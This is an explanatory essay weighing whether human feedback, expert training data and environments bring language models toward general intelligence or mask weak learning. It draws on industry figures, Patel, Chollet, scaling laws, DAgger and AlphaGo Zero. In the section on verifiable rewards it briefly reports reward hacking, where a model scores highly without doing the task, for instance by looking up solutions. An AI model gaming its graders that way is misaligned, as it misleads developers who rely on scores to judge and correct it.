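# Does Human Help Bring AI Closer to General Intelligence or Hide the Distance?

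## Where human help enters an AI system

People help AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce many of their correct answers. Specialists write worked examples for training, raters grade outputs, users supply hints when a system gets stuck, and researchers decide which of its results are worth publishing. The term "human feedback" covers any human judgement, correction or demonstration that improves a system or its answer.

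Researchers disagree about how this help relates to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and do the range of mental work that people do, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. On the substitute view, human help stands in for an ability that the machine lacks. On the route view, the machine acquires the ability through this help. On the partnership view, we should judge the human and the machine as one system instead of choosing between the other two views.

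The timing of human help matters a good deal, because we can conclude different things about a machine depending on whether people helped it a year before a question or halfway through its answer.

### One problem, three points of entry

One small counting problem is to find how many ways ten dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a strip two squares high and ten squares long. The answer is 89. Current language models find it easily, but problems they cannot yet solve go through the same stages.

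Some of the help comes months before anyone asks about the strip. A mathematician writes other tiling problems with full solutions, a rater compares two explanations and marks the better one, and a programmer writes a script that checks a model's final number against the known answer. The model produces attempts, and the developer's training software then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. No one needs to be present when the model is later asked the domino question.

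People can also help during the task. Suppose the model lists arrangements one at a time, miscounts and gives 84. A person might correct it by replying that 84 is wrong, or might offer a hint to look at the right-hand end of the strip. The strip ends either with one upright domino, which leaves a strip of length nine to cover, or with two flat dominoes, one above the other, which leave a strip of length eight. So the count for length ten is the count for nine plus the count for eight. With that rule the model only has to add: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89. The transcript ends with the model stating the right answer, even though the human supplied the idea that reduced the problem to addition.

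A system can also pass the case to a human instead of answering, which is called deferral. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes a demonstration in which Operator, an OpenAI agent for online errands, booked restaurants and bought concert tickets but handed control to the user for passwords and payment details. Many systems also run inside a harness, software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and retries. People write the harness, but no one has to step in while it runs. It might rerun a failed attempt at the domino problem or give the model a calculator.

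People can also help after the task by choosing among the model's answers. Suppose a model writes ten solutions, and a mathematician finds nine of them wrong and reports the tenth. The model produced the correct solution, but the mathematician identified it. This sorting takes a minute for the domino strip, because the answer is known, but it may take an expert weeks for an open research question. Anyone who sees only the reported solution can't tell that the other nine were wrong.

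An *assisted result* is one that a system reaches with human help during or after the attempt, and an *autonomous result* is one that it reaches without such help. Help before the attempt doesn't count, because every current language model has had plenty of it. A model that practised on a thousand domino problems and then answers "89" without help has therefore produced an autonomous result, but we would still have to judge separately how much that result shows about its general ability.

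### From hand-written rules to trained models

Expert systems, the best-known AI products of the 1980s, had no training stage. They stored knowledge as if-then rules, which programmers called "knowledge engineers" obtained by interviewing specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure customers' computer orders, and it came to hold thousands of rules. An expert system could apply only the rules people had written, so new products and odd cases required more interviews and more rules.

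Language models get most of their knowledge in another way. In *pre-training*, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then changes the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The value of −log *p* is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. People wrote nearly all of the training text, but mostly for other people to read. A model at this stage continues text plausibly. Given the domino question, it might answer or it might write four more exam questions, since some documents follow a question with its answer and others follow it with more questions.

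*Tuning on demonstrations* comes next. Contractors write requests and good replies to them, and the developer continues the next-token training on those pairs. The model now answers the domino question with something that looks like a solution.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge replies instead of writing them. The model produces several replies to one request, and raters say which they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It gives each reply a score *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. A modest number of human comparisons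 can therefore guide training on a very large number of replies. But the score predicts what raters like, so a fluent derivation of the wrong answer, 84, can score higher than a clumsy derivation of the right one, 89, if the raters don't check the counting.

In 2022, OpenAI combined these two steps to train InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs. Human evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, having trained it in much the same way, and training on human ratings became standard.

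Chatbots that developers had trained on ratings soon proved good at sounding clever but still too unreliable for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long report in Chinese based on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works.

That kind of automatic check, whether a test of code or a comparison with a known answer, supplies a *verifiable reward*. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a cycle in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software uses the scores to reinforce whatever succeeded. Some common algorithms do this by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries the domino problem 64 times and gets the correct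 answer, 89, twice. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is about 0.03. In a simplified version of the method, the two correct attempts are 0.97 above the average and the other 62 are 0.03 below it, and the update makes the steps in the two correct attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

Even when no human grades the answers, someone has to find problems of the right difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached around 70%. They also worried a lot about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. People have to repair a grader many times to make it robust against this.

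Laboratories have relied increasingly on these later stages. xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that for 18 months, all the gains in OpenAI's models came from post-training on the same base model.

### How specialists make expert data

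Automatic tests can't measure the quality of most professional work, such as a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies therefore pay professionals to produce *expert data* for training, which consists of worked examples, grades and scoring criteria.

One project in 凤凰网's report followed the usual sequence. Several hundred contractors wrote requests that a user might send to a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of the criteria that make an answer ideal. A single task took hours and then went to other workers for review. On other projects, people grade rubrics, use them to grade a chatbot's answers, or explain each step towards the ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.

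For the domino problem, a rubric becomes useful once the customer wants a proof as well as a number. It might give two points for showing that every covering ends in one of the two ways, one point for the starting values and one for the total, and deduct a point for any step given without a reason. A person or another language model can then use the rubric to score thousands of proofs, so a training run can use the mathematician's judgement without involving the mathematician again.

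Customers often want only tasks that current models fail, and these are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for the data company Surge AI. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, he has written problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then entered them into the latest ChatGPT and seen the answer within half an hour.

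Specialists also build *training environments*, simulated tasks with a scoring rule in which a model practises by trial and error. An environment may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as summarising revenue by region and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Others simulate a company. The data company Mercor has put lawyers, bankers and consultants into teams that play the staff of an invented firm. 凤凰网 describes one such team producing presentations, minutes and forecasts for a fictional mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A separate team used the files to write tasks that a model working inside the invented firm would fail, along with new rubrics and ideal answers.

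Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves. In China, demand has also moved from labelling towards tasks, environments and automatic checkers. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices there of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

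Some of this human expertise comes partly from AI. Data companies monitor contractors' screens and forbid them to use AI. But a retail specialist told 凤凰网's reporter that when the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring and asked chatbots how to stump them.

### The size of the trade in 2026

No independent count of these workers has appeared, and the sellers' numbers measure different things. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said its network includes more than 100,000. Scale AI, a rival, claims over 700,000 people with degrees, presumably counting everyone it could call on rather than only those working for it.

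Pay for AI trainers varies widely. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's website lists an average of $111 an hour, with $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while Mercor's own compilation of figures from job sites puts pay for AI trainers in general at about $31. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, found that on 4 December 2026 the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These advertised rates don't account for the unpaid waiting between projects that many workers describe.

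Mercor also says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, a sum repeated in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Spread over 30,000 people, that is about $930 a week each, enough to pay for a little over eight hours at the company's average rate. If both claims hold, the typical expert does this work part-time.

Better evidence comes from a Mercor financial document that the news site The Information obtained. According to the summary in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, so these developers paid this one supplier roughly $560 million in six months. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue went to contractors, which averages only about $2.3 million a day. But sales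 were climbing steeply, and at June's annual rate of $2 billion, the payments would be near $3.7 million a day. The claim of $4 million a day is therefore believable for the late summer, but less so for the year as a whole.

Inc. Russia, citing the technology site TechCrunch, puts annualized gross revenue at over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. With Mercor, the total is at least $3.5 billion a year, not counting Surge AI or Scale AI. But these rates are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and some of the money comes from customers other than AI laboratories.

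Less is known about what buyers spend. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Forbes has estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

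Supporters of the substitute view and of the route view both argue from this spending, so its size relative to computing costs matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from Anthropic's share prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. A billion dollars a year for environments would be about a twelfth of that rate. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compare human data with the computing that goes into training the models, which is a narrower item than everything a laboratory spends on research. Their conclusion seems to contradict the Anthropic figures, but human data could well cost more than training the models and still cost much less than a laboratory's research as a whole.

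## The case that human help hides a missing ability

A new employee who has never used Slack learns it in a few days by using it. AI laboratories buy copies of Slack for their models to practise in. On the substitute view, they do so because the models can't learn the way the employee does.

### What the laboratories' purchases imply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned this contrast into an argument that AGI is not close. He defines AGI by what it could do in the economy, as a system able to automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

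1. A learner close to human level would pick up skills on the job, as people do.
2. Laboratories are paying to build skills into their models one by one, such as navigating a website or writing a financial model in Excel.
3. So either the laboratories do not expect such a learner soon, or the spending is pointless, because the learner would acquire the same skills without it.

Patel thinks the first of these options is the true one.

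Patel supports the first premise with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel doesn't dispute this. But the training would cover only the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist has many other small tasks that vary between workplaces and even from day to day. She is valuable to her employer because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

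Some people who expect AGI within five years accept all of this but say it doesn't matter yet. They think laboratories only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, because millions of copies of it will then work out how to make machines learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He adds that a laboratory with this plan would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

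The point about PowerPoint is weak, since a company can sell slide-making to pay for its research. The point about the child is better, but a researcher can find out how to produce an ability without having it. Experiments on learning algorithms also give measurable results, because anyone can train a small model and check its error, and training on verifiable rewards works best when results can be measured this way. By June 2026 Patel himself was treating this as an open question and promising an essay on it. So he may well be right about what a human-level learner would do but wrong that AI progress has to wait for one.

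The second premise is right about what laboratories buy, but we can't tell from their purchases what the models learn. Practice in a thousand different programs might teach a model how to learn a new one. Patel's own essay includes a precedent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token, and the model turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is among those who have defended the route view in reply to Patel.

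If varied practice teaches models how to learn, each new skill should take fewer practice tasks than the one before. Otherwise, the number should stay about the same. We can't tell which is happening from total spending, because the steep rise in Mercor's sales could mean that every skill remains expensive or that laboratories are buying many more skills, and harder ones. We would need to know how many tasks each successive skill took, which laboratories treat as a trade secret.

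The conclusion also has a problem, because built-in skills earn money before a self-teaching model arrives. Suppose that a $300,000 copy of Slack brings in an extra $100,000 a month from customers. It pays for itself in three months, so a laboratory that expects a self-teaching model within a year should still buy it. We can then infer from the purchase only that the laboratory doesn't expect such a model within three months.

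In December, Patel agreed that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools once and share it across every copy of a model, but he thought people underrated how much of a job depends on the particular company. His June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, went further. It argues that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, but a developer can train a model that way and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel takes the laboratories' revenue as a sign that the value is enormous, which is hard to reconcile with calling the spending pointless.

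Companies don't usually pay for what they could get free, so the purchases are still good evidence that today's models don't learn new jobs as people do. The purchases are much weaker evidence about how long that will last.

### Expert systems and the "bitter lesson"

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who sees the trade in expert data as a large-scale repeat of the expert-systems era, except that companies now pay specialists for examples of their reasoning rather than for rules. Millidge says the effort this takes made him expect AGI slightly later, since it implies that the models lack the core of learning that an AGI must have.

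The economist Gary Smith also compares post-training to expert systems in Mind Matters' *Why LLMs (chatbots) Won’t Lead to Artificial General Intelligence*. He regards post-training as an attempt to clean up the mistakes of models that don't understand the text they process. Expert systems work well where the steps fit on a flow chart, as in tax software, but they are expensive to build and maintain, their knowledge needs constant correction, and they give unreliable answers to questions their makers did not anticipate. Smith expects post-training to have the same limits.

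The comparison with expert systems holds up well on cost but less well on unanticipated questions. An expert system such as XCON could do nothing with a case that its rules didn't cover. A language model has no separate rule for each case, because every training example adjusts the same weights, and it often answers questions that nobody prepared it for. We have to measure how often it does so correctly, and how far from its training, because we can't infer either from its likeness to expert systems.

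Smith puts most weight on another obstacle, uncertainty. Decisions such as whether to settle a lawsuit or whom to hire depend on probabilities that no formula supplies, and he claims that a language model could not conceivably produce subjective probabilities that match its user's beliefs. If the model asked the user for them, he says, it wouldn't be AGI. But a human lawyer also has to ask a client how much risk they will accept, and nobody counts this against the lawyer's intelligence. Smith supports his claim with examples of great economic forecasters but no experiment.

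The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" from the history of AI seems at first to count against relying on experts at all. Sutton argues that researchers who build their own knowledge of a field into a system do better for a while, then lose to methods that simply use more computation. His opening examples are chess and Go, and many people regard language models as another success for computation.

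*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, suggests that Sutton's argument leaves a gap, because it covers the knowledge researchers put into a system's design but not the knowledge that enters through the training data. A chess program can generate its own games by playing against itself, but a language model learns from text that people had to write. Sutton has since made a similar point on Patel's podcast, where he described language models as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" as well as a way of using massive computation. He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and lose to systems that learn from experience instead of from people.

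Rogers also explains why the method usually works well. A small number of patterns make up most of language, so almost any large sample covers the common cases. The rare cases form a long tail, and since nobody knows which of them the data missed, developers fix failures as they turn up. Rogers argues in her conference slides that text written by models doesn't fill these gaps, because it can teach the form of a summary but the facts have to come from people.

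She limits the claim to fields in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, unlike physics or abstract logic. This limit is sensible because a model that practises on unit tests or mathematical problems with known answers can find correct solutions that no person wrote down. But if Rogers is right about the remaining fields, dependence on human help isn't enough to support the substitute view, since even a perfect learner would have to get case law from lawyers and slang from the people who use it. Law students depend on human help too, and we don't conclude that they lack an ability. They need far less help than a language model does, so it is better to compare the amount of help.

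### Intelligence as efficient learning

Measuring learners by the amount of help they need has a well-known theoretical basis. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from its practice. A simplified version of his formula is:

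intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Skill* is the system's average score on test situations. *Priors* are the part of the solution the system already contained before training, and *experience* is the relevant new information it received during training. *Generalisation difficulty*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that we could not get from the simplest program that does perfectly on the practice material. The full formula also weights each task by its value and allows for training that sometimes fails.

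Suppose two systems learn to write proofs about covering strips with dominoes. Both reach a skill of 0.9 on tests with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so anyone who only marked their proofs would rate them as equal. Both also start with priors of 0.2. The first needs a few worked examples, with an experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9. The second needs a great many, and its experience is 2.8. (Experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts the same information again when a slow learner needs to see it again.) Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.15.

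If the developer of the second system pays mathematicians for more problems until the practice material covers every kind of problem in the test, skill rises to 1. But the simplest program that does perfectly in practice now also does perfectly in the test, so the generalisation difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. Expert data increases the denominator of the formula, and if it resembles the test closely enough, it also reduces the numerator to 0. This is why Chollet writes that unlimited training data lets experimenters "buy" skill in a way that masks the system's own power to generalise. Treating a model's earlier training as built in doesn't help, because that only moves the information from experience to priors, and both are in the denominator.

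Chollet thinks we make this mistake about machines because it is safe to infer general ability from skill in people. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through some general ability to learn. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to the intelligence of the people who made it. On this account, a model that writes good merger documents after training on thousands of examples from lawyers is using what the lawyers learned, and we still don't know how well the model itself learns.

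All of this depends on accepting Chollet's definition, and he says that others may be valid. Nobody can calculate his quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general method can find. Chollet designed *ARC*, a set of visual puzzles, to put the idea into practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This objection applies more to the puzzles than to the formula.

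Chollet also grants that skill at a task is a good measure when the task is all we want. A company that needs its tax returns done has no reason to care how many examples the model saw. The number matters when someone treats the tax returns as evidence that the model could handle work nobody prepared it for, which is part of what AGI means.

### Two hundred million words

In his June essay, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words from birth to adulthood. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold. If the ends of his range are 10 trillion and 100 trillion, the ratio is between 50,000 and 500,000, so he is rounding up, but this doesn't affect the argument.

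Models also learn inefficiently after pre-training. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training algorithm has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Specialists must first supply worked examples in each field so that the model gets some attempts right. Patel found data companies advertising jobs for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He concludes that models have improved mainly because they have more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently they learn from it.

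He also supports that conclusion with an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, he reasons, but they can't copy a secret training method that way, so data must be what matters. This is the weakest part of the essay. In December, Patel had suggested that companies stay close to each other because staff move, rumours spread and rivals reverse-engineer each other's work. Methods can spread in these ways too.

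One objection to the comparison with people is that newborns don't start from nothing, because billions of years of evolution were our pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning, including what the brain should treat as an error, and that each person still has to do the learning.

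But a short genome could still carry very useful assumptions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple video game. They finished the normal version in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that players couldn't recognise them, they took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Much of what looks like fast learning was knowledge the players already had, some from evolution and a lot from childhood. The essay therefore describes learning to drive in 30 hours as fine-tuning after two decades of pre-training.

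Patel's second answer avoids this difficulty by supposing that the trillions of tokens only bring a model level with an educated adult. The adult can then learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, but the model still needs the experts, even though it has now had its equivalent of evolution and childhood. This comparison also matters most for human help, since expert data comes after pre-training.

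Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose views the LessWrong essay discusses, agrees in the comments that it's unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with everything a self-driving car has seen. But he says no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then have 30 hours of lessons, and drive like a person. The essay's author thinks it about 60% likely that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from around two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment, and even if it succeeded, the car would need hundreds of times as much driving as the teenager.

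Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that, counting sight, sound and touch, people receive the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The LessWrong essay suggests the total could be higher still, matching or exceeding the data used to train the leading models, which would remove the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives some support to the idea that children get a lot from sources other than text. It describes language models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they gained less than models trained on artificial text.

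Patel answers that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra billions of tokens can't be what makes humans intelligent. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, which seems doubtful because a signing child may follow conversation for much of the day. Blindness is stronger evidence for his argument. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he had not checked the figure. If he is right, someone born blind would miss nearly all the data that is supposed to close the gap, but would lose very little ability outside tasks that need sight.

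### Why larger models would not close the gap

The remaining objection is that a model as large as a human brain might learn as efficiently as the brain does. Larger models learn more from the same data, and Patel estimates that the leading ones have roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights), compared with 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Patel replies that even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

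He bases this on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since no one can know for certain how a text will continue. The second term is the extra error from limited model size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents as *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

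Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the second term by *a*% of its value, and the missing tokens raise the third term by *b*% of its value. At the best split of the budget, known as the compute-optimal point, these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The model term is therefore b/a = 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times as large as the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The model term falls to zero, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without any change in the loss. Because the data term varies as 1/D^0.28, we can divide the number of tokens by

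(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So an infinitely large model needs about an eighth of the data, and Patel's "factor of ~10" slightly overstates the reduction, in the objection's favor. Dividing his gap by 8.5 leaves a ratio between about 6,000 and 60,000.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data, refitted the formula and found that the original fit had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. With their constants, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion training tokens to match Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is still nearly a thousand times the number of words in Patel's estimate of a human upbringing.

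It depends on starting from the compute-optimal point. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same formula allows the training text to be cut about 60-fold with the original constants and 175-fold with the revised ones. So some of the gap for such models comes from a commercial choice and has little to do with poor learning. But even the larger cut leaves about 90 billion tokens.

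More seriously, the formula is least reliable in the situation where Patel applies it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that it assumes every training token is new, whereas anyone short of data would train on the same text several times. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted badly for models with very little data for their size, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) rejects the formula when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

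Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford tested that case directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a childhood. With standard methods, adding parameters eventually made results worse, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models helped again once the researchers raised the penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, to as much as about 30 times the usual setting. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models improved results further. The researchers estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination, however much computing power it had. In a separate test, they gave an already trained model extra training on mathematical text, and 4 billion tokens with their methods beat 73 billion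 with the usual ones.

So better training can save data in ways the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for, and Patel's limit applies only to making present models larger. But the savings so far are small compared with the gap. No experiment has shown that Kim and colleagues' factor of 5 can be multiplied by the formula's factor of 8.5, and even if it could, the remaining ratio would be more than a thousand at the lower end of Patel's range.

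Readers who commented on Patel's essay made a different objection, that loss is not the same as ability. People would do much worse than a language model at predicting the next token, so equal loss is an odd standard for comparing the two. A small fall in loss might also bring a large gain in some skill, such as learning from examples in a prompt. The Chinchilla calculation can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure learning after training.

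*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) avoids the difficulty by measuring how children and models learn individual words. Frank used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months to fit a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as age to the power κ. If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 20% between 20 and 24 months, in proportion to the total number of words heard. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. With a κ of 11, the odds rise about sevenfold over those four months. When he trained small GPT-2-type language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

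This supports Patel's suggestion that humans are on a different scaling curve from present models, because children get better at learning words as they go and the models did not. The cause of the difference is less clear. Children's memory and processing speed also mature over those years, and parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child is. The models were tiny by current standards and had only ordinary pre-training. Frank notes that rapid word learning may appear in models trained in how to learn. If it does, training can supply the missing ability.

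## The case that human help leads to general ability

On the route view, the amount of help a model needed in training matters less than whether it still needs that help. Developers can withdraw help by letting the model work alone after training, or by training the next system without some of the human input and checking whether it does as well. If that input was making up for an ability that machines lack, the new system should do worse, but in several well-known cases it did better.

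### How corrections become competence

A model can work without its teachers only if training has prepared it for its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out when training does this in imitation learning, where a program learns to choose the actions an expert would choose. They tested their method on a racing game, among other tasks. In the game, an expert's demonstrations nearly always show the car on the road. A program that copies them well may still drift onto the grass now and then, where it has no example to follow, so it makes another mistake and ends up even further from anything it has seen.

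Suppose a run lasts *T* steps, and the program errs on a fraction ε of steps in situations the expert also reached. Ross and colleagues show that a program that copies the expert's driving can then average up to εT² more wrong steps per run than the expert. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 more wrong steps. The bound grows with the square of T because an early mistake can make every later step wrong. In those situations, the program makes 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If all of these come at the first step and the program never recovers, one run in ten has 100 wrong steps, so the average over all runs is 10. If the mistakes were spread evenly along the run, the average would be about 5.

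Their remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program drives, and for every situation it got into, including those on the grass, the expert records what they would have done. The program then trains on all the examples so far and drives again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is on the order of uTε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake adds only the wrong step itself, *u* is 1 and the extra cost is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the worst case for copying.

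The improvement requires the expert to label situations the learner itself gets into, because more demonstrations of perfect driving would still include no driving on the grass. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If recovery takes five steps, the cost is 0.5, but if the car can go over a cliff at the start, *u* may be as large as *T*, which brings the cost back to 10. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *u* × *T*, and even then the theorem allows a further constant cost, so 0.1 shows how the cost scales and is not a guaranteed value for a particular run. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, although the grass may be harder to drive on than the road. The proof relies on strong convexity, a mathematical property that the training of large neural networks generally lacks.

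A language model writing a long solution is in much the same position as the car, because every token it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. Tuning the model on demonstrations trains it to copy them. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, as DAgger does, but supplies a score instead of the right action, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The theorem still explains how a teacher's corrections can make a learner competent enough to work without the teacher.

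However, the guarantee covers only the task the program practised. It is also relative to the expert's performance, so a program that learns every correction perfectly will only drive as well as the person correcting it. A machine needs some other source of feedback to do better than its teachers.

### Go without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. It had learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a new program, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without the human games. It started with random weights and played random moves.

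In each position, its network estimated how promising every move was and who would win. A search then ran 1,600 simulations from that position and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, so the next search began from better estimates. The search labelled positions that the program itself had reached, as the expert does in DAgger, but unlike a human expert, it got better as the program did.

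After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the win to the program no longer being limited by human knowledge. The match can't establish that by itself, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points to the program's rating, and a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

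Silver and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons. They trained a network of the same design on human games. This network remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. They then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and relied on handcrafted features of the board.

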